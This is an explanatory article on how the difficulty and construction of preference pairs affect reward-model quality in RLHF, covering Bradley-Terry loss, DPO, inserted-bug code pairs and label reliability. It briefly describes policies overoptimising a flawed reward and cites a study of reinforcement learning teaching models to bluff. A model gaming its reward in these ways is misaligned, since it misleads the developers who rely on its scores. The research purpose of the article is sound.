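# How the difficulty and mix of preference comparisons affect reward model quality

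## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what makes a comparison hard

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people, or another judge, would prefer that response. Developers of AI chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. The reward model learns from comparisons, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers have to decide which comparisons to collect and which to keep, and researchers disagree about what to do with pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart.

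### From a prompt to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this last step the language model is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions.

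Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" The language model writes two responses. Response A recommends cold water and blotting, and response B recommends bleach, which ruins wool. An annotator marks A as better, so A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single score. It scores A and B separately, and training adjusts its parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. After training on many thousands of pairs, it can score responses that no annotator has seen, and the policy trains on those scores.

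The annotator in this example never said how much better A was, so the reward model can only learn the size of the difference from the pattern of wins and losses across the whole dataset.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The standard way to turn wins into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If one writes the strength of a response as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, the chance that a judge prefers A to B becomes

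$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

If two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 1.0, the gap is 0.2 and the formula gives the higher-scoring response a 55% chance of winning. The model therefore predicts that about 45 annotators in 100 would pick the other response. If the rewards are 4.0 and 1.0, the gap is 3 and the chance rises to 95%.

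Training minimises the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label in the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.05 when the reward model scores the preferred response 3 points above the other. When the preferred response is only 0.2 points ahead, the loss is 0.60, slightly below the 0.69 for a model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. When the preferred response is 3 points behind, the loss is 3.05.

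This formula describes human labels only under strong assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spelled out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The assumptions are that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better, and that the differences between biases follow the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt. The last assumption rules out the possibility that some prompts divide people more than others.

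The data are also much sparser than in the model's older uses. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking that used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. A single comparison isn't enough to determine how good the response is, so the reward model has to generalise from other pairs whose responses have similar features. Sun and colleagues also note that a reward model can pick the best response as long as it puts the scores in the right order, even if the spacing between them is wrong.

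The spacing between rewards is in any case hard to recover. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a version of the model in which each prompt has its own noise scale, and the chance that one response is preferred depends on the reward difference divided by that scale. A difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and a difference of 3 with a noise scale of 3 both give a 73% chance, so no number of win-or-lose labels can distinguish the two cases.

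The quality gap is the true difference in quality between two responses, which nobody observes directly. The reward gap is the difference between the scores a particular reward model assigns to them, and it is only an estimate of the quality gap.

### KL divergence, DPO and overoptimisation

A policy trained only to maximize reward can drift into text quite unlike what it wrote before. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained policy, subtracts each response's log probability under the starting model from its log probability under the trained policy, and averages the differences. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the policy often writes responses that the starting model would almost never have written. Most RLHF systems subtract a multiple of the divergence from the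 reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the policy that would maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. That policy has an exact formula, and one can solve it for the reward. The reward of a response turns out to be $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes that response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one compares two responses, so the implicit reward gap between A and B is

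$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ stands for probabilities under the policy and $\pi_0$ for probabilities under the starting model. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the pairs directly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has made the chosen response 20 times as likely as before, and left the rejected one alone, has an implicit reward gap of 0.3. Many experiments on hard pairs use DPO. They bear on reward models because the loss has the same form, though the thing in training is a policy.

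*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made it measurable with a simulation in which a "gold" reward model replaces human labellers, so that true quality is known by construction. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods also overoptimise, and fitted the same kind of curve to them using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting because the policy does get better at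 earning reward, and the fault lies in the reward. For example, if a reward model cannot distinguish a working program from a broken copy of it, the policy has no incentive to write the working one.

### Five meanings of "hard"

A hard pair is a pair that is difficult to rank, and researchers measure the difficulty in at least five ways.

The easiest measure uses ratings that are already in the dataset. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, subtract the rejected response's rating from the chosen one's, both given by language models, and count a small difference as hard. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of about 61,000 pairs, roughly half the pairs differ by less than one point. Human annotators can provide similar information by stating how strongly they prefer a response, as they do in HelpSteer3. Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator at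 a time from that dataset and looked at cases where the others agreed on the better response. The held-out annotator sided with them 96% of the time when the stated preference was weak and every time when it was stronger. In an invented example, a judge rates two essays on the causes of the First World War, giving 8 to one about alliances and 7.5 to one about domestic politics. They are a close pair, meaning the quality gap is small, though they may not share a sentence.

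Other researchers measure difficulty with a model instead of a judge. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) compute the implicit reward gap with a model that has already been through DPO, typically not the one they go on to train, and treat the pairs with the smallest gaps as the hardest. They argue that a gap near zero marks a pair on which the model is undecided. However, the reward gap can be tiny even when the quality gap is large. For example, two summaries of a court case might be worded differently throughout, with one relying on a judgment that does not exist. A lawyer with a database would find the error in a minute, but a reward model without that information might score the summaries 1.3 and 1.2.

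Qi and colleagues, however, order pairs by the signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −3 comes ahead of a pair with a gap of 0.1. In the −3 pair, the model firmly prefers the response that the label rejects, so it is not undecided.

Two responses can be very similar in text but differ greatly in quality. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart two responses are in the reward model's final layer, which represents each text as a list of numbers. In the paper's examples, a refusal of a harmful request is far from an answer to it, while a correct piece of code is close to a nearly identical one with a logical error. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances of any category. In a more extreme, hypothetical case, two programs differ only in that the first uses `<` and the second uses `<=`, which makes the second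 read past the end of a list and crash. Running both programs would show which one to label as better.

Annotators often disagree about a pair for reasons that have little to do with how close the two responses are in quality. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read, the most common cause was the preferred length of the answer. Unclear prompts and differences over format or taste were also frequent, while errors in the responses accounted for a minority. For example, if a user asks what a black hole is and gets one answer of 60 words and another of 600, five annotators might split three to two even though each is confident. A reward model may also score one answer well above the other in such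 cases. Zhang and colleagues trained one on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, and its average reward gap was 1.22 on pairs where annotators diverged, compared with 1.57 where they agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50/50 split among anonymous annotators who must choose a winner can come from three different populations: people who answer at random, two camps with firm and opposite views, or people who see no winner. Asking each annotator to judge the same comparison twice exposes the camps, because people with firm views repeat their answers. It doesn't distinguish people who answer at random from people who see no winner, which requires giving annotators the option to abstain.

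The remaining measure is based on when a model learns a pair during training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the point in DPO training after which the implicit reward gap stays above 0.4 for the rest of training. They compute it on pairs outside the training data. Across 40 runs (four models, each trained on ten subsets), 300 test pairs reached their learned step in much the same order. Finding the learned step requires a check after every update, so they also use validation loss as a substitute that takes less compute. They train on half the data, record the loss on each pair in the other half, and average over three rounds. The two measures correlate at 0.92 to 0.93.

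A pair that is hard in this sense can still be easy for any human reader to judge. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in exactly two sentences. The chosen response complies, the rejected one gives five well-informed sentences, and every annotator picks the first. A model that has mostly seen detailed answers win may score the longer response 3 points higher, for a loss of 3.05, and take a long time to unlearn the habit. Mislabelling alone does not seem to explain the harm from training on high-loss pairs, because the harm remained when Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the 40% with the highest loss. They attribute it to the limits of the model and report that larger models could make use of more of the hard pairs. If so, difficulty depends partly on the model being trained.

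### The question

Hard pairs may teach a reward model finer distinctions, or they may mostly add noise. A reward model that already gives the right response a 95% chance has little left to learn from that pair. A good policy also writes responses that differ in small ways, so the reward model will have to judge small differences. But close pairs get more wrong labels. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed less when the systems being compared were close in quality.

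Experiments have not settled whether to keep or drop the hardest pairs, and different definitions of difficulty do not fully explain the conflict. Qi and colleagues recommend keeping the pairs with the smallest signed reward gaps, while Gao and colleagues recommend dropping the pairs with the highest validation loss. Validation loss is the logistic loss applied to the implicit reward gap, so it rises as the signed gap falls. For any one model, the two measures therefore rank pairs in the same order, and one team keeps the end of the ranking that the other drops. The disagreement must come from the model that computes the gap, the data it ranks, the share of pairs kept, or the model then trained on them.

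## How comparison pairs are built and how alike the two responses are

Reward models trained on the same number of pairs can perform very differently depending on where the responses came from. How a pair is built largely determines the quality gap between its responses. It also determines how else they differ, which matters because an ordinary preference label doesn't include the reason for the preference. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, call a difference material if it affects factual correctness, the soundness of the reasoning or something the prompt explicitly asked for. Length, decorative formatting and filler are immaterial unless the user requested them. If an annotator prefers a correct 40-word answer to an incorrect 200-word one, a reward model can reproduce that preference by scoring short answers higher.

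Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before choosing one, pick the right response for the wrong reason. They compared the models' critiques with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3. Among correct choices, the critique missed the humans' main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether the critiques matched. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for matching the human critiques, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 71.3% to 73.8%.

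### Two samples from one policy

The simplest way to build a comparison pair is to sample the policy twice on the same prompt. Both responses tend to have the policy's usual length, layout and phrasing, so a reward model can't predict the label from signs of which model wrote each response. They also resemble the responses the reward model will have to score later. The quality gap varies with the prompt. A competent policy asked for the capital of Peru will answer "Lima" twice, so the two responses won't differ in any way that matters. If the prompt asks for a proof, the policy may succeed once and fail once.

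*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes comparison pairs built from 80,000 prompts. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters wrote both responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o picked the better one. Because the model is so small, both responses may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one.

Programming problems allow more reliable labels because the code can be tested. *CodeScaler* (2026) sampled eight programs per problem from a policy in the middle of reinforcement learning, then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, producing 52,574 pairs.

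A problem yields a pair only if its eight programs include both a pass and a failure. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight yield a pair. The share falls to 34% at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and to 8% at 1% or 99%. The pairs therefore cluster on problems that are neither very easy nor very hard for that policy. The gap in quality between the two programs varies more, since a program that fails one test in fifty counts as a failure just like one that doesn't run at all.

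*CodeScaler* also added pairs in which the rejected program solves a different, randomly chosen problem, for about 30% of the samples. Any programmer would find these pairs easy, but they are meant to stop the policy from earning a high score with good code that is unrelated to the question.

### Samples from different models

Developers who want a wider range of quality can sample from several models. *AceMath* (2024) sampled four responses to each mathematics problem from each of 14 models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and sorted the 56 responses by whether they agreed with a reference answer. If 40 are right and 16 are wrong, there are 640 ways to pair a right response with a wrong one for that problem.

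However, most of the wrong answers will probably come from the weaker models, which also write differently. A reward model could then learn to recognise Llama 2's style instead of errors in the algebra.

Although UltraFeedback draws on 17 models, about half its pairs have a rating gap of less than one point. Pang and colleagues found that only 7,387 pairs, or 12% of the dataset, have a gap below half a point, so most of the small gaps are between half a point and one point. In a separate dataset of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla, about half the pairs also have a gap below one point. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in some UltraFeedback pairs, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary.

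Using more models does not guarantee more varied responses. TuluDPO, which has 272,898 pairs, shares many prompts with UltraFeedback. Where the two datasets' responses to the same prompt differ, Djuhera and colleagues describe the differences as generally minor and mostly stylistic. They suspect that similar families of models generated the responses.

Djuhera and colleagues also scored the pairs with a reward model called FsfairX. For HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,700 prompts with human ratings, the reward gaps cluster around zero, which they take as a sign that most of its pairs contain responses of similar quality. UltraFeedback's gaps extend further above zero, but the comparison favors UltraFeedback because FsfairX was trained on it.

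### The best and worst of many samples

Another way to widen the gap is to sample many responses, score them all and keep only the highest and the lowest. If the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, two random samples differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The average gap between the best and worst response is 2.06 with four samples, 2.85 with eight and 3.53 with sixteen, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

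These figures assume a perfect judge. Real judges make errors, so the top response usually ranks first partly because its score was too high, and the bottom response ranks last partly because its score was too low. If the scoring errors vary as much as true quality does, the top and bottom scores among eight responses will be about 4.0 standard deviations apart, but the true qualities of those two responses will differ by only 2.0.

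Choosing the best and worst responses can also introduce a difference unrelated to quality. A judge that favors long answers will tend to pick a long response as the best and a short one as the worst, even if length and quality are unrelated in the policy's samples. A reward model trained on these pairs will learn the same bias.

### A good response with an error inserted

Developers can directly control the material difference between two responses by inserting an error. They take a correct response, have a model or a script break one thing, and label the original as chosen. Nobody has to compare the two responses, which are usually near-copies. Math-DPO-10K uses a similar idea in mathematics, pairing correct steps of long solutions with erroneous alternatives (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026).

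Code-Preference-Pairs applies the method to programs. It appeared in 2024 and has more than 55,000 pairs, and several teams have since used part of it to train reward models. According to *RM-R1* (2025), a model added deliberate bugs to the original code. Further processing swapped broken and corrected versions and removed comments about the errors, since a remark such as "off by one here" would reveal which program was broken.

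Removing those comments still leaves other differences between the two programs. Djuhera and colleagues describe the chosen program as having inline explanations and the rejected one as having a bug with nothing that points to it. They also report that the dataset often contains pairs that differ only in whether they have inline comments. Both programs in such a pair do the same thing, so all a reward model can learn from the pair is to prefer commented code.

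According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, removing error comments makes it impossible to recover the preference from style. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) likewise describes the pairs as containing subtle logical errors that take a deep understanding of the program to spot. Neither description fits the comment-only pairs. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 900 might have comments only in the chosen program, and the other 100 might have equal numbers of comments in both. A reward model that picked the program with more comments and guessed when the numbers were equal would reach 95% pairwise accuracy without understanding any code.

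FsfairX agreed with the labels more often on Code-Preference-Pairs than on the other four datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, where it agreed with 70% to 80% of them. They suggest that syntax errors and missing features make the better program easy to identify, but FsfairX would also agree more often if it favored code with comments.

The bugs do seem to be useful for training. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on each of the five datasets in turn, and Code-Preference-Pairs gave the best results on programming. On HumanEval, a test that runs the model's programs, the share of correct solutions rose from 57.9% to 70.7%. Comments in the code don't affect this score. But accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 55.0% to 45.1%. Because every pair in the dataset is about code, the experiment can't separate the effect of near-copy pairs from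 that of training only on code. It also trained a policy rather than a reward model.

The evidence for reward models is thinner and less encouraging. The training data for *RM-R1* included 8,000 near-copy pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models chose correctly on 55% and 56% of the code pairs in RM-Bench, a test set that includes deliberately inserted errors. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison doesn't show how the models would have done without the near-copy pairs, but 8,000 of them were clearly not enough to raise accuracy far above chance.

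Another problem is that a changed program may still be correct. For example, if a loop finds the largest number in a list by updating its maximum whenever the next number is larger, changing `>` to `>=` makes it update on ties too, but the result is the same. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches models to bluff, filters out such cases. The researchers made one-place changes to reference solutions for 974 Python problems, such as swapping a comparison or shifting an index by one. They kept a changed program only if it failed at least one hidden test and the original passed them all, which left 7,358 confirmed bugs across 726 problems. Their held-out set pairs every buggy program with the original, so the bug is the only difference. They did not train a reward model on these programs, but the check would work equally well for preference pairs.

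### A response that someone has improved

Editing works in the opposite direction, turning an acceptable response into a better one. Meta did this on a large scale for Llama 3, a family of models it released in 2024. Annotators compared responses from two different models, chose the better one and rated how strongly they preferred it. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen response by editing it themselves or by giving a model feedback to revise it. This produced a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses, from best to worst, which contains three ordered pairs.

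Meta also discarded samples with similar responses and trained on those in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This filter was based on judged quality, not overlap in wording. An edited response can repeat most of the original and still be clearly better, so Meta could remove pairs of similar quality while creating pairs with very similar wording. But if editors mostly add missing material, the edited responses will be longer, and length will then help predict which response is labeled as preferred.

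When a programmer revises a file, the old and new versions form a comparable pair. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) collected code from before and after merged GitHub changes that touched a single file. These pairs contributed to a dataset of more than 350,000 code comparisons covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They wanted this wider range because the existing test sets for code reward models contained only correct and buggy Python solutions. A revision can make a program faster but harder to read, so the better version depends on the criterion, and users of their reward models can specify which of the five to apply.

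A language model can also create a pair by editing a response. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) combines pairs from code revisions with pairs in which one model drafts faulty code and a second model improves it.

A model asked to fix a broken program may not return a near copy. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the researchers told models to correct buggy code and "not rewrite everything from scratch", then trained one by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests. It learned to rewrite the code anyway. They measured this with token edit distance, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that must be inserted or deleted to turn one program into the other. The edits stayed small when they added a second model, a discriminator, to the training. Developers who want near-copy pairs from a model editor would benefit from measuring the edits and rejecting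 large ones.

### Editing responses to expose shortcuts

Small edits can also show whether a feature affects a reward model's score, because a counterfactual version of a response changes that feature and leaves the rest alone. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with two scored responses and a proposed reason for the difference in their scores. The researchers add the feature in one edit, remove it in another and score the results again. If the score moves as expected both times, they count this as stronger evidence that the reason is right. On Code-Preference-Pairs, one could add comments to the broken programs and strip them from the correct ones. If FsfairX's scores rose and fell with the comments, its high agreement with the labels would be little evidence that it recognizes correct code.

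*DynaCF* (2026) uses counterfactual edits to adjust how much weight a sample gets in training. Fixed rules alter surface cues in the chosen response while preserving its main content. If the rules produce no valid edit, the sample keeps its original weight. The researchers chose rules over free rewriting by a language model because a model might change more than intended, which would make a shift in the score hard to interpret.

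Chen and colleagues supervise the model's reasons for choosing a response and leave the pairs unchanged. The model lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, and judges both responses against those criteria before it picks a winner. In reinforcement learning, the model gets no reward if it picks the wrong winner. If it picks the right one, its reward is the fraction of a reference list of differences and criteria that it matched, so matching two of four items gives 0.5.

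The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% on the chat part of RM-Bench, and no other team's model in the comparison exceeded 69.8%. On code it scored 63.2%, below the 66.6% of a competing model built on the same base model. The method seems to help most when style distracts from content, and telling the model to ignore comments and formatting does not help it find a bug.

### One prompt, three pairs

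Consider the prompt "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers." A policy writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The function is correct for every list that contains at least one number.

The developers could sample the policy again and get a function that always returns `s[n // 2]`, along with a friendly paragraph about what a median is. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 3 instead of 2.5, so a test with an even number of items is enough to label the pair. A reward model can learn from this pair about a mistake the policy actually makes, but it can also learn to penalize friendly paragraphs, since the losing response had one. To correct this, the dataset needs other pairs in which the response with the explanation wins.

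They could instead break the original by changing `- 1` to `+ 1` in the last line. The function now returns 3.5 for the same list and crashes on a list of two numbers, though it still handles lists of odd length. The programs differ by a single character, so only the bug can explain the label, and the reward model must become sensitive to that character to fit it. However, the policy may never make this mistake. A reward model that has learned to detect it could still miss the error the policy tends to make, which is returning `s[n // 2]` for every list.

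A human editor might start from the correct version and add two lines that raise a clear error message when the list is empty. The original also fails on an empty list, but with an obscure index error. Both versions return the right median for every other list, so a test suite that only checks medians would score them equally, and the label has to come from the editor's judgement. A reward model can learn from this pair to reward proper handling of bad input. After training on enough edits of this kind, it may also learn to favour longer programs.

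## How reliable the labels are when two responses are close

When no test can show which response is better, the label comes from a judge, and judges make more mistakes as the quality gap shrinks. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label is 50% for two equally good responses and rises towards 100% as the gap grows. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this assumption.

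Suppose the quality gaps between paired responses follow a normal distribution around zero, as they would if both responses in each pair were sampled from one policy. Annotators then label 67.5% of pairs correctly if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 77.8% if it is 2. Sun and colleagues calculated these figures, but they report them for standard deviations of 1 and 2 in the quality of single responses. By their own formula, the gap between two such responses has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, so a standard deviation of 1 per response should give 72.5%. An annotator twice as sensitive to quality labels as accurately as an ordinary annotator would on gaps twice as large.

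Real annotators agree about as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. Two Bradley-Terry annotators who each label 72.5% of pairs correctly would agree on about 64% of them. Agreement of 63% could therefore mean that each annotator gets more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, assuming one response in every pair is better.

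Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, because such responses differ more in quality on average. More of the labels would then be correct, but fewer would concern the small differences a reward model has to judge when a good policy answers the same prompt twice.

### Three reasons for a split vote

Ten annotators might split six to four because the difference is real but hard to see. Suppose a user asks what a £1,000 loan costs over a year at 1% a month, with nothing repaid until the end. One response says £126.83 and the other, which forgets compounding, says £120. Both look right to an annotator who doesn't check the arithmetic. More time or a calculator would show which is correct. More annotators would also help, but only if most of them get it right. If most forget compounding, extra votes make the wrong label look more certain.

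Annotators might also split because the two responses are equally good. For example, "fermé le lundi" and "fermé tous les lundis" both work as French translations of "closed on Mondays" for a shop sign. Annotators who must pick a winner will still pick one, but the reward model should learn to score the two responses equally.

In other cases, annotators disagree because they want different things. Suppose a user asks how to respond to a friend's bad novel, and one response recommends candour while the other recommends kindness. Every annotator may be certain, and none of the ten labels is a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a reward gap of 0.4 to a 60% majority here, just as it would if 60% of annotators had noticed the compounding error.

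*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no underlying preference and answer only because someone asked. The pipeline in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps labels that differ only in degree. For example, if one annotator rates two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad", they agree on which response is better and disagree only about the size of the gap.

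### Judging the same pairs twelve times

If small reward gaps mark unreliable labels, a second judge should disagree with those labels more often. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 response pairs that annotators ranked for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the data, used it to compute the absolute reward gap for 512 training pairs, and sorted those pairs into fifths by gap. GPT-4 judged each pair 12 times.

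In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half the pairs, and it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, fewer than 40% of pairs got a unanimous verdict, and nearly 40% got verdicts between 6–6 and 9–3. Lin and colleagues report agreement with the original labels below 50% in this group, but their wording is unclear about whether that figure covers the whole fifth or only the pairs with split verdicts. Each fifth has about 100 pairs, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

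GPT-4 usually had a consistent preference even on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. More than 60% of the verdicts in the bottom fifth were 10–2 or more lopsided, while 12 coin tosses would be that lopsided only 4% of the time. GPT-4 may have detected real differences that the reward model missed, or it may have had consistent preferences that the annotators didn't share.

Asking one model 12 times is also different from asking 12 people. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. On average, 11 verdicts were enough for their majority to match the 50-verdict majority with 95% probability,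 while the least stable tasks needed 15.

However, repeating a comparison shows only which response that judge tends to prefer. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of tasks. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested. Both models come from the same company, so judges from different companies might agree less.

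### How many labels a contested pair needs

Lin and colleagues calculated how many labels it takes to estimate the share of annotators who prefer a response. An estimate within 10 percentage points takes $z^2p(1-p)/0.1^2$ labels, where $p$ is the true share and $z$ depends on the confidence required. At 95% confidence, a pair with $p = 0.5$ needs 97 labels and one with $p = 0.7$ needs 81. At 75% confidence, the same pairs need 34 and 28. They conclude that labelling every pair this thoroughly would cost too much.

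A developer who only wants to know which response most people prefer often needs fewer votes. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, a majority vote among 15 of them picks it about 95% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, the same reliability takes about 270 votes. The number of votes needed rises with the inverse square of the distance from an even split, so halving that distance roughly quadruples it.

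The developer could instead label 97 pairs once each. Many of those labels would be wrong, but a reward model learns from all the pairs together, so random errors on pairs with similar features partly cancel.

### Do large gaps reduce the error in the loss?

Lin and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring pairs with large gaps. They argue that the loss on a pair should ideally weight each possible label by the share of people who would give it. Ordinary training treats a single label as certain. They measure the harm as the squared difference between the two losses, averaged over the dataset.

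For one pair, let $\Delta$ be the reward gap in favour of the response with preference chance $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.5. Lin and colleagues assume that the recorded label always names this response. The difference between the losses then simplifies to $(1-p)\Delta$ in size, and the average squared error is

$$E\left[(1-p)^2\Delta^2\right].$$

Their published result is

$$\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (E[p]-1)^2\right]\,E[\Delta^2].$$

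The bracket equals $E[(1-p)^2]$. The researchers conclude from it that the error falls when preferences are stronger on average and vary less. The formula multiplies the bracket by the average of $\Delta^2$, as if $(1-p)^2$ and $\Delta^2$ were uncorrelated. But the researchers estimate $p$ as $\sigma(\Delta)$, so as the gap grows, $\Delta^2$ rises and $(1-p)^2$ falls. With that estimate, the formula is exact only if every pair has the same absolute gap, and otherwise it overstates the error. The derivation is in an appendix to an extended version of the paper.

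One can avoid the multiplication by calculating the error pair by pair. Since $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, the preference chance determines everything:

| Preference chance | Reward gap | Squared error if the label always names the preferred response | Mean squared error if the label is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.065 | 0.151 |
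| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.077 | 0.307 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.048 | 0.435 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.002 | 0.209 |

Under Lin and colleagues' assumption, a perfectly ambiguous pair contributes no error, because a reward model that scores both responses equally has the same loss whichever wins. The error peaks when one response has about a 0.78 chance of being preferred. A dataset in which that chance is 0.8 for every pair has about nine times the error of one in which it is always 0.55. The published formula gives the same answer here, because all the gaps within each dataset are equal. In their conclusion, the researchers overlook the formula's second factor, which grows as the gaps widen.

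The assumption about the label is also unrealistic, since annotators sometimes pick the less popular response. In the last column of the table, they do so with probability $1-p$. The mean squared error is then $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, which peaks near $p = 0.92$. Before squaring, the error is random and averages zero, so its effect shrinks as the dataset grows.

Close pairs may still be poor training data. Training follows the gradient of the loss, and the random part of the gradient is largest when labels are split evenly between the two responses. This is a better argument against close pairs than the one in the paper. Lin and colleagues also trained models on filtered data, and those results don't depend on the formula.

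### Ten reward models vote on the labels

Wang and colleagues used reward gaps to look for bad labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged this gap across the models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on the label.

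The sign of the gap can determine whether a pair looks clear or mislabeled. One pair, about how to study for a test, had an average gap of −5.86. Lin and colleagues use the absolute gap, which would place this pair among the clearest in the dataset, but Wang and colleagues keep the sign, which places it among the likely errors.

They compared the original labels with GPT-4's on validation data, in groups of 500 pairs. Agreement was 96% in the group with the highest average reward gaps, 54% in the group near zero and 16% in the group with the most negative gaps. Near zero, the labels therefore barely predict GPT-4's choice. In the most negative group, reversing the labels would raise agreement to 84%. Many of the suspect labels are therefore on pairs where the reward models score the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, so the models don't rate these pairs as close.

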